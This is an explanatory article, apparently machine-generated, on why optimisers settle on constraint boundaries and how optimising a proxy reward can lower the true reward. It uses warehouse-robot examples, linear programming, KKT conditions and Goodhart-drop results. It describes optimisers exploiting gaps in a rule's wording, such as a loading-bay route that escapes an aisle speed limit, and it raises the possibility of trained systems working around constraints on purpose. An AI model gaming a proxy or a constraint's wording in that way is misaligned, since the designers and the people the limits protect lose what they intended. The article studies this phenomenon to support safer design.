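# Why optimisers push against constraints written into reward functions

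## What does it mean to write a constraint into a reward function?

A reward function assigns a number to each situation a machine may be in and each action it may take there. Engineers use reward functions to set goals for artificial agents, which they build or train to make the total reward large. Pursuing a large total without limits can have bad results, so designers often add limits such as a cap on speed, a penalty for spillage or a list of forbidden outcomes. Several formal results suggest that strong optimisation tends to end exactly on such a limit, or at an option just outside its wording, and that things the designer cared about can be lost there. How far this holds depends on assumptions that are easy to miss, partly because "constraint", "optimiser" and "push" each have several meanings.

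### Agents, rewards and optimisers

The usual setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and returns a number called the reward. Researchers call this arrangement a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the reward function as R(s, a, s′), the reward for moving from state s to state s′ through action a, and treats the shorter form R(s, a) as interchangeable with it. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state.

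An invented example, with invented numbers below, is a robot that carries parcels around a warehouse. Its state includes its position and load, its actions are motor and steering commands, and its reward function gives one point for each parcel it puts down at the right bay. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

Rewards arrive over time, so the agent needs a way of adding them up. The standard total is the discounted return,

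G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a separate survey of the same name, works out a case: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that comes after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84. Discounting therefore favours getting there sooner. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Since chance enters both the environment and many policies, the quantity to maximise is the expected return, the average over all the ways that things may go. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy beats.

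An "optimiser" can be either a planner or a training process. A planner uses a model of the world to compare options and return the best one. Murphy notes that dynamic programming can solve for the optimal policy if the model is known and the problem is small enough to write out as a table. A training process typically has no such model. It repeatedly runs a policy, records the states, actions and rewards, and adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the reward. Training therefore selects a policy for the reward it gets, but the definition of a policy doesn't require it to calculate or represent reward.

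Real optimisers also vary in optimisation pressure, the general name for how strongly a process favours higher reward over lower. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats this strength as adjustable. In one of the paper's two versions, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and a smaller α means stronger optimisation. If two actions differ in Q by 1, the agent picks the better one about 2.7 times as often as the worse at α = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at α = 0.1.

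### Limits of the world, bans and penalties

Suppose a robot's motor can't drive it faster than 5 metres per second. The designer could fit a governor that cuts the power at 2 metres per second, or leave the motor alone and have the reward function subtract points for time spent above 2. People call the motor's limit, the governor and the penalty "constraints on speed", but the three affect an optimiser quite differently.

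The motor's top speed is a limit of the world, so it constrains every policy even if nobody writes it into the reward function. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper by Neth, represents such limits with a model from the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, a state of the world is a list of features, each with a minimum value, and a cost function determines which combinations are possible with finite resources. Because resources are scarce, an optimiser can increase one feature past some point only by reducing another.

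The governor is a hard constraint. It removes options from the feasible set, meaning the options that the world and the hard constraints allow, regardless of how much reward they would have brought. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise define the problem as restricting the policies to a feasible subset and then choosing the best of those.

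They also find seven common ways of writing the safety condition, and the choice between them matters more than one might expect. Suppose the designer will tolerate ten seconds of speeding per shift. A limit on the *expected* total allows a policy that never speeds on nine shifts out of ten and speeds for a hundred seconds on the tenth. A limit on the total that must hold with certainty on every shift rules out that policy, but still allows all ten seconds in one burst past a pedestrian. A limit that must hold with certainty at every time step allows no burst. All three are hard constraints, and a designer could describe any of them as "we limited speeding".

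A penalty is a term in the reward function that subtracts value when the agent crosses a limit, but the agent can still cross it. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) gives a simple version. If a run's total D of the constrained quantity stays within a cap, the run keeps its ordinary return; if D exceeds the cap, the run loses λD, where λ is a positive number that the designer picks. The paper describes this as handling the constraint "in a relaxed manner". For example, let D be the number of seconds spent above 2 metres per second, with a cap of ten seconds and λ = 0.01. Suppose that each delivery earns one point and takes 100 metres of driving, and ignore discounting. Ten minutes at 2 metres per second yields 12 deliveries, and ten minutes at 5 yields 30. The fast run loses 600 × 0.01 = 6 points, which leaves it with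 24 against the slow run's 12, so the agent does better by speeding. A penalty is therefore weaker than a ban, at least until λ is large enough.

Some limits make no difference to what the optimiser does. A constraint is *binding* if the best option would change without it, and *slack* if it would not. The governor at 2 metres per second is binding, since a faster robot would deliver more. A governor at 6 would be slack on a motor that stops at 5. So would a ban on loads over 40 kilograms in a warehouse where nothing weighs more than ten. The status can change without anyone touching the constraint: fit a motor that reaches 8, and the governor at 6 starts to bind. Years of trouble-free running with the old motor would have told the engineers nothing about whether that governor worked. (How much reward a small relaxation of a binding constraint would buy is its *shadow price*.)

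### The written rule and the intended one

The warehouse's owner wants parcels to reach the right people, intact, with no one hurt on the way, but the reward function only counts parcels put down at bays. The *true reward* is what the designer wants, and the *proxy reward* is the imperfect stand-in that the system maximises. Karwowski and colleagues think one should often treat the reward function as a proxy from the start, because complex tasks are so hard to specify in full.

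Neth concentrates on proxies that leave features out, as the parcel count leaves out breakage, but mentions two other ways a proxy can be wrong. It may include all the right features but give them the wrong weights, as when a box of medicine and a box of paper clips earn one point each. Or it may measure something else that correlates with the goal, such as distance driven, since busy robots usually drive further. These faults need different remedies, because adding a missing feature does not correct wrong weights.

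Constraints have the same gap. The *intended constraint* is that the robot must not run anyone over, and the *written constraint* is that it must not exceed 2 metres per second in the aisles. The two gaps are independent, so a designer can write the reward function perfectly and the constraint badly, or the reverse.

In practice, though, they tend to occur together. Designers often add a constraint because they know the proxy is crude, and the constraint then has to cover the part of the goal that the reward function omits. In the warehouse, only the speed rule protects people on foot. If its wording misses a case, no other term in the objective covers it.

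### What "push" can mean

The claim that optimisers push against constraints can mean any of three things: that the best permitted option lies on the limit, that reward would rise if the designer relaxed the limit, or that the search finds options just outside the limit's wording. These claims are easy to confuse, but an argument for one does not by itself support the others.

With the governor at 2 metres per second, the robot drives at 2 all day and would deliver more if the governor were set to 2.1. Here the best option lies on the limit, and relaxing the limit would improve the result. These two conditions often hold together, but either can hold without the other. Suppose parcels start to fall off above 2 metres per second, so that deliveries peak at exactly that speed. The robot still drives at the limit, but raising the limit would gain nothing, so the constraint is slack by the definition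 above. If instead the gearbox has only two speeds, 1.5 and 3, the robot drives at 1.5, below the limit of 2, but raising the limit to 3 would double its deliveries.

The claim about wording is different again. The written rule covers only the aisles, but people also walk in the loading bay, and there is a route through it. An optimiser that compares all the routes may well send the robots through the bay at 5 metres per second, where the aisle limit doesn't apply. If that route is as short as the one through the aisles, lifting the aisle rule would not raise the reward. An inspector who looked only for robots running at their speed limit would miss the problem.

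So the claims need different evidence. Watching a system is enough to tell whether it is at a limit. To find out whether relaxing the limit would improve the result, one has to solve or run the problem again with a different limit. To tell whether the system has exploited a loophole in the wording, one has to know what the designer meant, which data on speeds can't show.

None of the three requires the system to dislike the constraint or have any attitude to it, so "push" is a figure of speech here. The reward function and the feasible set determine where the best option lies and how much a looser limit would be worth, whether or not a machine ever searches that set. A planner returns the option on the boundary because that option has the highest reward. A training process arrives at it because it kept adjusting the policy towards whatever earned more reward. Whether some trained systems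 also come to represent their constraints and work around them on purpose is a separate, empirical question.

### Russell's remark of 2014

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, gave a much-quoted statement of the worry in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), one of the replies to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) on the website Edge. Lanier had argued that talk of machines taking over was a kind of religious mythology, and that the real danger lay in any device able to do physical harm, whether or not an algorithm directed it. Russell's title recalls the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the hope of power from the atom as moonshine, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

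AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* records that Russell's concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", not consciousness. He defined quality as the expected utility of the outcomes. He said that a system optimising an objective that depends on only k of the n variables describing the world "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if we care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the stories of King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the lamp.

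The word "often" matters in that sentence, because an omitted variable moves to an extreme only if moving it helps with something that the objective does include. The parcel count includes neither the wear on the warehouse floor nor the colour of the robot's casing. Floor wear will rise as far as top speed can drive it, because going faster delivers more parcels and also wears out the floor, while the colour will stay as it is because changing it doesn't help with deliveries. "Extreme" means the furthest point that the world allows, which may be a catastrophe or only the loss of a millimetre of concrete a year. Neth takes the remark as the intuition behind an argument against maximising proxies, and then asks what else must be true before "extreme" implies "bad". Later sections test when the remark holds, beginning with the geometry that puts so many best options on a boundary.

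## Why does the best option so often lie on the limit?

Suppose the warehouse robot chooses x, the number of parcels it delivers per hour, and earns an hourly reward of 10x − x²/2. In this invented formula, each parcel adds ten points, and the second term subtracts points for wear and breakages, which grow faster than the delivery rate. The designer caps x at 6.

The best choice is x = 6, the cap, because at any slower pace the cap still allows a slightly faster one, which earns more. At x = 5, for example, the reward is 37.5, and at 5.1 it is 37.995. Going slightly faster also raises the reward at 5.9 and 5.99. At 6, a faster pace would still earn more, but the cap rules it out.

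### One small step

The same argument works when an optimiser can vary n things. Each option is then a point in n-dimensional space, and the reward's *gradient* at that point is an arrow in the direction in which the reward rises fastest. *Geometric optimality*, a set of teaching notes, gives a rule for minimising a cost that also applies to rewards once the signs are flipped. For rewards, the rule is that a small enough step raises the reward if it makes an angle of less than 90° with the gradient. An interior point of the feasible set has some room on every side, so the optimiser can take a small step straight along the gradient. Unless the gradient is zero, this step raises the reward, so the point was not the best. The best option is therefore either an interior point where the gradient is zero, such as a peak, or a point on the boundary.

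A step uphill can lower the reward if it is too large. If we raise the robot's cap to 12 and start it at 9, the reward is initially 49.5. A step of 0.5 raises it to 49.875, but a step of 3 overshoots the peak and lowers it to 48.

The argument also assumes that small steps are possible, which they are not for the robot with a two-speed gearbox. And it assumes that a best option exists. If the rule were "fewer than 6 parcels an hour" instead of "at most 6", and the robot could average any fraction, then 5.9 would be worse than 5.99, which would be worse than 5.999, and so on without end. *Geometric optimality* lists conditions that guarantee a best option: the feasible set contains at least one option, includes its boundary and has a finite extent, and the objective varies without jumps. Limits on time, energy and space usually make the extent finite, even where the designer has written no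 limit.

A point strictly inside the limits can be best only if the reward's slope there is zero in every direction. With one quantity to choose, that is a single condition, and the robot's reward meets it at x = 10. With fifty quantities, all fifty slopes must be zero at the same interior point. If increasing even one of the quantities always raises the reward, no interior point can be best. This is a reason to expect the best option to lie on a limit, but how often it does depends on the reward functions people write.

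### From the edge to a corner

A linear reward changes at a fixed rate with each quantity, such as one point per parcel, so its gradient is the same everywhere. Unless all the rates are zero, the gradient is never zero, and the reward has no maximum inside the limits.

If the limits are also linear, the feasible set has flat sides, and if it is finite in extent, it is a polytope, such as a polygon or a box. A linear reward over a polytope always reaches its maximum at a vertex, which is a point where enough independent limits meet to fix its position (two in a polygon, three in a box).

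*Lecture 5* (2022), from a course at Brown University, proves this in two stages. The best points themselves form a flat-sided set, which has a corner, and that corner must also be a corner of the whole region. The reason is that a best point can be a blend of two other points only if both of those are best as well, since otherwise the blend would average out below the maximum. The notes also show that corners exist at all by walking from limit to limit, and the same walk gives a more hands-on proof of the theorem:

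1. Start at any best point. If it is not a vertex, there is some line through it along which one can move a little way both forwards and backwards without breaking a limit.
2. The reward cannot rise in either direction, because the point was best. It cannot fall in either direction, because a linear reward that falls one way rises the other way. So it stays constant along the line.
3. Walk along the line until a new limit blocks the way, as one must eventually do in a region of finite extent. The limits that held exactly at the start still do, because the line runs along them, and now there is one more.
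4. Repeat from the new point. In n dimensions the walk reaches a vertex after at most n rounds, and the reward has not changed on the way.

The theorem guarantees that some best option is a vertex, but there may be others. If two neighbouring vertices tie for best, so does every point on the edge between them. More generally, as *Math 210 Notes* prove, the best options are exactly the weighted averages of the best vertices. If the reward is constant, every point is equally good, including those in the interior.

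The simplex method searches by starting at one corner and moving to a neighbouring corner with a higher reward until no neighbour is better. In each move it leaves one limit and travels until it hits another. *Lecture 5* begins an example with a reward of 2x₁ + 5x₂, where both quantities must be at least zero and there are three further limits, which are 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 4, x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 9 and −x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3. From (0, 0) the method increases x₂, which adds more reward per unit than x₁, until the third of those limits stops it at (0, 3) with a reward of 15. It then follows that limit to (1, 4), where the reward is 22, and stops there because the next corner has a reward of only 20.8.

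Karwowski and colleagues point out that a policy's expected return is a linear function on a polytope of policies, so the theorem also covers reinforcement learning.

### Rewards that curve

The corner result extends from linear rewards to convex ones. A function is convex if its value at a weighted average of two points is never more than the same weighted average of its values at those points. An example is x², which gets steeper further from zero. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of the corners, so a convex reward at any point is at most the weighted average of the corners' rewards, which is at most the reward at the best corner. Heinz Bauer's theorem covers regions with curved sides. It states that a continuous convex function on a closed, bounded and convex region reaches its maximum at an extreme point, meaning one that does not lie between two other points of the region.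 For example, every point on the rim of a disc is extreme.

Diminishing returns give the opposite curve, called concave, as in the robot's 10x − x²/2. Only concave rewards commonly have a single best option strictly inside the limits, but concavity doesn't guarantee one. A reward of √x has diminishing returns but never stops rising, so an optimiser will take as much x as the limits allow. For the best option to lie inside the limits, there must be a point within them beyond which more of everything adds nothing to the reward or reduces it.

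### The gradient at a corner

How can we tell which corner is best without trying them all? *Cones in Linear Programming* (Anstee, 2020) works through a small case that can be read as a loading problem. The robot carries an average of x₁ boxes and x₂ letters per trip, so fractions make sense. It can hold at most ten items, and letters may outnumber boxes by at most two. A box earns 2 points and a letter earns 1. Neither number can be negative. The feasible set therefore has four corners: (0, 0), (0, 2), (4, 6) and (10, 0), with rewards of 0, 2, 14 and 20 respectively.

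The best load is ten boxes and no letters, because a letter is worth half as much as a box and takes up a place that a box could fill. Linear rewards tend to produce such all-or-nothing results even for things the designer remembered to include.

To see it geometrically, give each limit an arrow that points straight out of the feasible set. For "at most ten items" the arrow is (1, 1), and for "no fewer than zero letters" it is (0, −1). Both limits are *active* at (10, 0), meaning that they hold exactly. The reward's gradient is (2, 1), and

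(2, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (0, −1).

The gradient is thus a sum of the outward arrows with no negative multipliers. Anstee proves that a feasible point is optimal for a linear reward exactly when the gradient can be written this way using only the limits active at that point. This is not possible at (4, 6). The outward arrow of the letters rule is (−1, 1), and building (2, 1) from (−1, 1) and (1, 1) requires multiplying (−1, 1) by −0.5. The minus sign means that moving away from the letters limit, by replacing letters with boxes, would increase the reward.

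All the arrows that can be built this way at a point form its *normal cone*. *More on normal cones, and a first taste of duality* (Farina, 2025) derives the cone from the active limits alone. No limits are active at an interior point, so its cone contains only the zero arrow, and the point can be best only if the gradient there is zero. On a flat side, the cone is a single outward ray. At a corner, it includes every arrow between the outward arrows of the sides that meet there.

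The fan is wider at sharper corners. In the plane, its angle is 180° minus the corner's angle, so the 45° corner at (10, 0) has a fan of 135° and the 135° corner at (0, 2) has a fan of 45°. The four fans together fill the plane, so every direction of reward has a best corner, and ties occur only where two fans share an edge. Anstee shows the effect of tilting the reward. When letters and boxes are worth the same, 4/3 points each, (10, 0) and (4, 6) tie. As a letter's value rises past a box's, the best load jumps from no letters to six.

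The example also shows that an option can lie on the boundary without being at every limit. The best load fills the robot to capacity and contains no letters, but it is far from breaking the rule that letters may outnumber boxes by at most two. If a designer had written that rule for safety, the vertex theorem would give no reason to think the optimiser was pushing against it. The theorem guarantees that some limits are active, but these may all be limits of the world or of arithmetic, such as the fact that nobody can carry fewer than zero letters.

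### When rewards or limits are curved

For rewards and limits with curves, the corresponding rule is the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. William Karush stated them in an unpublished master's thesis in 1939, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published them in 1951. At the best point,

gradient of the reward = λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ + …,

where each a is the outward arrow of one limit, every λ is zero or more, and λ is zero for any limit that the point does not touch.

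The same rule applies to a helium balloon in an attic, with lift as the gradient. The balloon rises until the forces from the roof panels it touches cancel the lift. Each panel can only push inwards, so no λ is negative. A panel that the balloon doesn't touch exerts no force, so its λ is zero.

A point can satisfy the optimality conditions without being the best option, just as a balloon in a roof with several alcoves may settle in one that is not the highest. *Geometric optimality* shows a problem with a curved constraint where four points satisfy the gradient condition. One is the best, another is best only among its neighbours, and two are peaks of the cost being minimised. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, shows that every point satisfying the conditions is a best point if the reward is concave and the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between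 any two of its points. Every best point also satisfies the conditions in this case, provided that some option satisfies the curved limits with room to spare.

### What a looser cap would be worth

The delivery robot's problem is well-behaved in this sense. It has one limit, x ≤ 6, whose outward arrow is +1. The slope of 10x − x²/2 is 10 − x, which equals 4 at x = 6, so λ = 4.

That number is the shadow price of the cap. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that in such problems λ is the rate at which the best attainable value changes as the limit moves, provided that this value changes smoothly. Here a cap of 6 gives a reward of 42. Raising the cap to 6.1 lets the robot deliver 6.1 parcels an hour for a reward of 42.395. The gain of 0.395 is close to the shadow price times the change in the cap, 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

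| Cap (parcels an hour) | Robot's choice | Reward | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 42 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 49.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 12 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

With a cap of 12, the robot stops at 10 because the wear and breakages from an eleventh parcel would outweigh what it earned. Raising the cap to 100 or removing it would not change what the robot does.

A cap of 10 is active but slack, like the speed limit in the warehouse where parcels start to fall off just above it. (*Lecture 5* would call it binding, since the notes use "active" and "binding" as synonyms.)

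A shadow price applies to small changes. At a cap of 6 the price is 4, but three more parcels of allowance add 7.5 points rather than 12, because each further parcel is worth less than the one before. Cutting the cap from 6 to 2 lowers the score by 24 points, more than the 16 calculated from the price. Boyd and Vandenberghe derive a general inequality that covers both cases. For a maximiser, it means that the price never understates the gain from loosening a limit or overstates the loss from tightening it.

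When a slack limit starts to bind, relaxing it begins to increase the reward. Suppose the robot's battery supports only 8 parcels an hour. Under a cap of 6 parcels an hour, a larger battery would add no reward. If the cap is raised to 9, the robot stops at 8 because of the battery. Increasing the battery's capacity would now add reward at a rate of 2 per parcel, while raising the cap further would add none.

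### Spending the whole budget

Economists use the same reasoning about shoppers. Suppose a woman has £20 to spend on tea and coffee and always prefers a bit more of either. She will spend all of it, because if she had £1 left, she could improve her basket by adding more tea. If she would rather save some of the money, economists can treat savings as another good, so she still uses the whole budget. The shadow price of the budget is the extra satisfaction that one more pound would buy. It falls to zero only if she wants no more of anything, which is the robot's situation under a cap of 12.

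A firm with a profit floor behaves similarly. Suppose its managers maximise sales revenue but must make a minimum profit, and that q units bring in 20q − q² and cost 4q. Profit is highest at 8 units, where it is 64, while revenue is highest at 10 units, where profit is 60. If the floor is 63, the managers make 9 units and a profit of exactly 63. If the floor is 50, they make 10 units, and the floor doesn't affect their choice. An owner who set the floor at 63 because she needed 63 has no complaint. She has one only if she also wanted more profit where possible, which would have required a different instruction.

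A haulier who fills each lorry to its rated load makes fewer journeys than a rival who stops well short, and the engineers who set the rating have already allowed for bumps and worn brakes. Nobody thinks the haulier is being reckless, or that the shopper is testing her budget. If a limit is drawn correctly, its designer would accept every option it permits, including those on the edge.

The robot's cap might be 6 because the packers at the bay can unload six parcels an hour. In that case 6 is the right pace, and a robot that kept to 5 would leave the packers idle for part of the hour and lose 4.5 points of reward without making anyone safer. If the packers could manage only five, the cap would be wrong, but a robot that stopped at 5.5 would still bring more than they could unload.

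## How can pressing on a limit reduce what the designer wanted?

A correctly drawn limit is harmless if the reward function ranks the permitted options as the designer would. Suppose it doesn't. A warehouse supplies a hospital, and its robots can move at most 1.5 tonnes a day of stationery and medicine combined. The reward function counts parcels. Stationery comes in smaller parcels, so a tonne of it earns 2 points and a tonne of medicine earns 1. The warehouse's owner values a tonne of stationery at 1 and a tonne of medicine at 2. (All these numbers are invented.)

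If the robots carry x tonnes of stationery and y tonnes of medicine, the feasible set is the triangle where x and y are at least 0 and x + y is at most 1.5. The proxy reward is 2x + y and the true reward is x + 2y. An optimiser starts with a quarter of a tonne of each and follows *steepest ascent*, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first that is the direction of the gradient, (2, 1), so it adds two kilos of stationery for every kilo of medicine. Both loads grow, so the true reward rises too. Once the robots are full, the proxy can rise only if stationery replaces medicine. Each tonne swapped adds one point to the proxy and subtracts one from the true reward.

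| Point on the path | Stationery | Medicine | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Robots full | 0.92 | 0.58 | 2.42 | 2.08 |
| Best corner for the proxy | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The owner's reward fell only after the optimiser had reached the capacity limit and began moving along it. While there was spare capacity, adding more of either load raised both rewards, although they were highest at different proportions. Once the robots were full, the optimiser could only swap one load for the other, and every swap that raised one reward lowered the other. The owner still ended up with twice the reward of the starting load, but would have done better if the optimisation had stopped earlier.

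Karwowski and colleagues show that the same thing can happen to the policies of any agent in a finite Markov decision process. They connect it with Goodhart's law, which people often state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The fall in true reward from its peak, here from 2.08 to 1.5, is a *Goodhart drop*.

### Policies as points

A day's load is a point in a plane, but a policy is harder to picture, and its expected return can depend on the action probabilities in complicated ways. The way round this is to describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list with one entry for each state s and action a:

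η(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

Each entry of a policy's occupancy measure records how often the policy takes a given action in a given state, with later times discounted. For example, a robot might always be in the same state and each minute either deliver or wait. If it delivers with probability 0.7 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, its occupancy measure is 7 for delivering and 3 for waiting, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10.

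The expected return is the sum of each entry multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so it is linear in the occupancy measure. If a delivery earns 1 and a minute's wait earns −0.5, the robot's expected return is 7 × 1 − 3 × 0.5 = 5.5. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) similarly states that, in tasks of fixed length, a policy's expected loss depends only on its occupancy measure, so two policies with the same measure count as one point.

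A list of numbers is achievable exactly when no entry is negative and the visits balance, meaning that the total for each state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all the states before. These conditions are linear, so the achievable measures form a polytope. Because there is one balance equation per state, the polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions for |S| states and |A| actions. For the one-state robot, it is a one-dimensional line segment from (10, 0), where the robot always delivers, to (0, 10), where it always waits.

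The ends of that line are deterministic policies, which never randomise, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that the same is true of corners in general. They start with the occupancy measure of a policy that randomises and pick a deterministic policy that uses only actions the first one sometimes takes. They then subtract the largest multiple of the deterministic policy's measure that leaves no entry negative. The remainder, once rescaled, is the measure of a policy with fewer random choices. Repeating this finitely many times expresses the original measure as a weighted average of deterministic ones.

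On each side of this polytope, some entry is zero, so an optimiser reaches a side when its policy stops taking some action in some state. The designer wrote none of these limits, but a hard constraint can add another flat side, such as a cap on the expected discounted time spent speeding. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the best permitted policy reaches such a cap exactly if every policy with the highest unconstrained return would exceed it.

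Suppose the cap is 10 seconds of expected speeding time per shift, the best unconstrained policy uses 60, and the supposed best permitted policy uses only 6. An agent could choose between the two at random at the start of each shift, following the unconstrained policy 7% of the time. Its expected speeding time would be about 9.8 seconds, which the cap allows, and its expected return would be higher than the 6-second policy's because the unconstrained policy has a higher return. A single policy exists with the same occupancy measure as this mixture, so the 6-second policy was not the best permitted policy.

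### The angle between two rewards

A reward function also has one number for each state and action, so it can be drawn as an arrow in the same space as the occupancy measures. But part of that arrow may have no effect on how policies rank. If the one-state robot gets an extra point every minute, whatever it does, its rewards for delivering and waiting change from (1, 0) to (2, 1). Every policy's return rises by 10, so their order stays the same, even though the two arrows point 26.6° apart.

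Karwowski and colleagues remove the irrelevant part by projecting each reward onto the directions in which one can move within the polytope. The angle between the projections is the *projected angle*. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 180° when the orders are opposite. In the one-state example, both arrows project onto the direction from waiting to delivering, so their projected angle is zero. The triangle already fills its plane, so projection removes nothing and the projected angle is the angle between (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its cosine is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2)/5 = 0.8, which makes the angle 36.9°.

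### After the first turn

In the interior of the polytope, steepest ascent moves straight along the projected proxy. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward, the true reward rises for as long as the path stays in the interior, so a Goodhart drop can begin only when the path reaches a boundary. When the path hits a face, it turns to follow the part of the proxy that lies within that face. If the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward, the true reward starts to fall.

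Karwowski and colleagues show that pressing on a limit can reduce the true reward only if the angle between the true reward and the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and the outward arrow of the limit's face. In the triangle, the capacity limit's outward arrow is (1, 1), which is 18.4° from the proxy. The true reward is 36.9° from the proxy, so a drop is possible.

Pressing on a limit doesn't necessarily reduce what the designer wanted. A second owner might value stationery at 2.2 a tonne and be willing to pay 0.4 a tonne to avoid the medicine. That reward, (2.2, −0.4), is also 36.9° from the proxy, but on the other side. Along the same path, it rises from 0.45 to 1.78 when the robots are full, then to 3.3 at the corner. The last stretch is the most profitable part for this owner. An observer who saw only the proxy reward could not tell which owner the robots were working for.

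Most polytopes have many more sides than a triangle, so a path of steepest ascent may turn many times. After each turn, the path's direction is at least as far from the proxy's own direction as it was before. Suppose instead that the proxy rose faster per unit of distance on the second leg than on the first. A straight line from the start of the first leg to the end of the second would then also be steeper than the first leg. The polytope is convex, so it contains that line, and steepest ascent would have taken it from the start.

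This is also why pressing harder is riskier. Let φ be the angle between the optimiser's current direction of travel and the proxy, and θ the angle between the proxy and the true reward. In the worst case, the angle between the direction of travel and the true reward is φ + θ, and the true reward can fall only if this sum exceeds 90°. In the interior φ is 0°, so the sum is 36.8°. On the sloping side of the triangle φ is 71.6°, so the sum is 108.4°. As φ grows, continuing would lower more of the possible true rewards. A particular true reward may still rise all the way to the last corner, as the second owner's does.

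Karwowski and colleagues illustrate this with an environment of two states and two actions, whose polytope can be drawn in two dimensions. They choose a true reward, a distant proxy and another proxy halfway between the two. Training on the halfway proxy causes no drop in the true reward. With the distant proxy, the true reward rises until training reaches the polytope's border, then falls as the path bends towards a different corner. As the proxy changes gradually, the best deterministic policy switches all at once. The triangle works the same way because the proxy lies in the normal cone of (1.5, 0) and the true reward in that of (0, 1.5).

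All this assumes that training roughly follows steepest ascent, which Karwowski and colleagues expect of most methods because they resemble gradient ascent. Real training can depart from it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. If a bad output's proxy reward is above the policy's initial average but below that of the truly best output, training may stall near the bad output for a time, even though the proxy ranks the best output correctly.

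### A rule for stopping

Since the trouble starts only after a turn, a designer might stop the optimisation in time. The designer sees only the proxy, but may be able to say that the true reward lies within some angle θ of it. Theorem 1 of the paper determines what this is worth. Let J₁ be the expected return under the proxy, A and B two policies, and L the length of the projected proxy. For θ up to 90°, some reward within θ of the proxy ranks A above B exactly when

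(J₁(B) − J₁(A)) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < L sin θ.

The left side is the proxy's gain per unit of distance travelled from A to B. It equals L cos φ, where φ is again the angle between the direction of travel and the proxy. The theorem therefore follows because cos φ is less than sin θ exactly when φ + θ is more than 90°. If the gain is large enough, moving from A to B doesn't lower any reward within an angle θ of the proxy, but if the gain is below the threshold, the move lowers at least one of them.

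Corollary 1 turns this into a rule to stop before the first step whose proxy gain per unit of distance falls below L sin θ. In the triangle, L is √5, or 2.24, and sin 36.9° is 0.6, so the threshold is 1.34. The gain in the interior is 2.24 per unit of distance, so the process continues. On the sloping side the gain is 0.71, so the process stops as soon as the robots are full. The first owner gets a true reward of 2.08 and avoids the fall to 1.5. The second owner, whom the rule must also protect, gets 1.78 and misses the rise to 3.3.

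The rule is more cautious when the bound θ is larger. With θ at 10°, it lets the process continue until the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below 17% of its interior value. With θ at 60°, the threshold is 87%, so even a fairly small turn is enough to stop it. In the triangle, the gain on the sloping side is 32% of the interior gain, so the rule would let the path continue only if the designer could bound the angle at 18.4° or less.

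Karwowski and colleagues describe the stopping point as the point on the path that maximises the true reward in the worst case. In the triangle, this is correct for the gain since the start. When the robots are full, every candidate true reward of the same length as the proxy has gained at least 1.33, and any further swap reduces the first owner's gain. However, the description is wrong for the total reward if the optimiser can take small steps along the side. Swapping a further 83 kilos of medicine for stationery gives a load of 1 tonne and half a tonne, worth exactly 2 to each owner, whereas the worse-off owner had 1.78 at the stopping point.

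A second method in the paper finds such compromises directly by searching for the policy with the best worst case. It splits the occupancy measure into a part that points along the proxy and a part at right angles to it, and maximises the first minus tan θ times the second. In the triangle this selects the load of 1 tonne and half a tonne, which points along (2, 1) and so has no part at right angles. This load still fills the robots to capacity, but it avoids the extreme corner because moving further along the limit would make one of the possible owners worse off.

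### How often the drop occurs

To find out how common Goodhart drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated a range of small environments. Some were square grids, 2 to 14 cells wide, with exits at two corners. Others were grids with a cliff along the bottom, where an agent next to the edge might slip. They also generated branching trees and environments with up to 512 states and randomly drawn transitions. The discount factor ranged from 0.5 to 0.99.

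For each environment, they drew two rewards at random and then set a random share of the values to zero. They took one as the true reward and blended it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. Then they optimised each proxy at 27 levels of pressure. One version of the optimiser chose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), as described earlier. The other received a bonus for keeping its choices random, and this bonus shrank as the pressure rose. Both versions behave almost randomly at low pressure and approach the proxy's best policy at high pressure.

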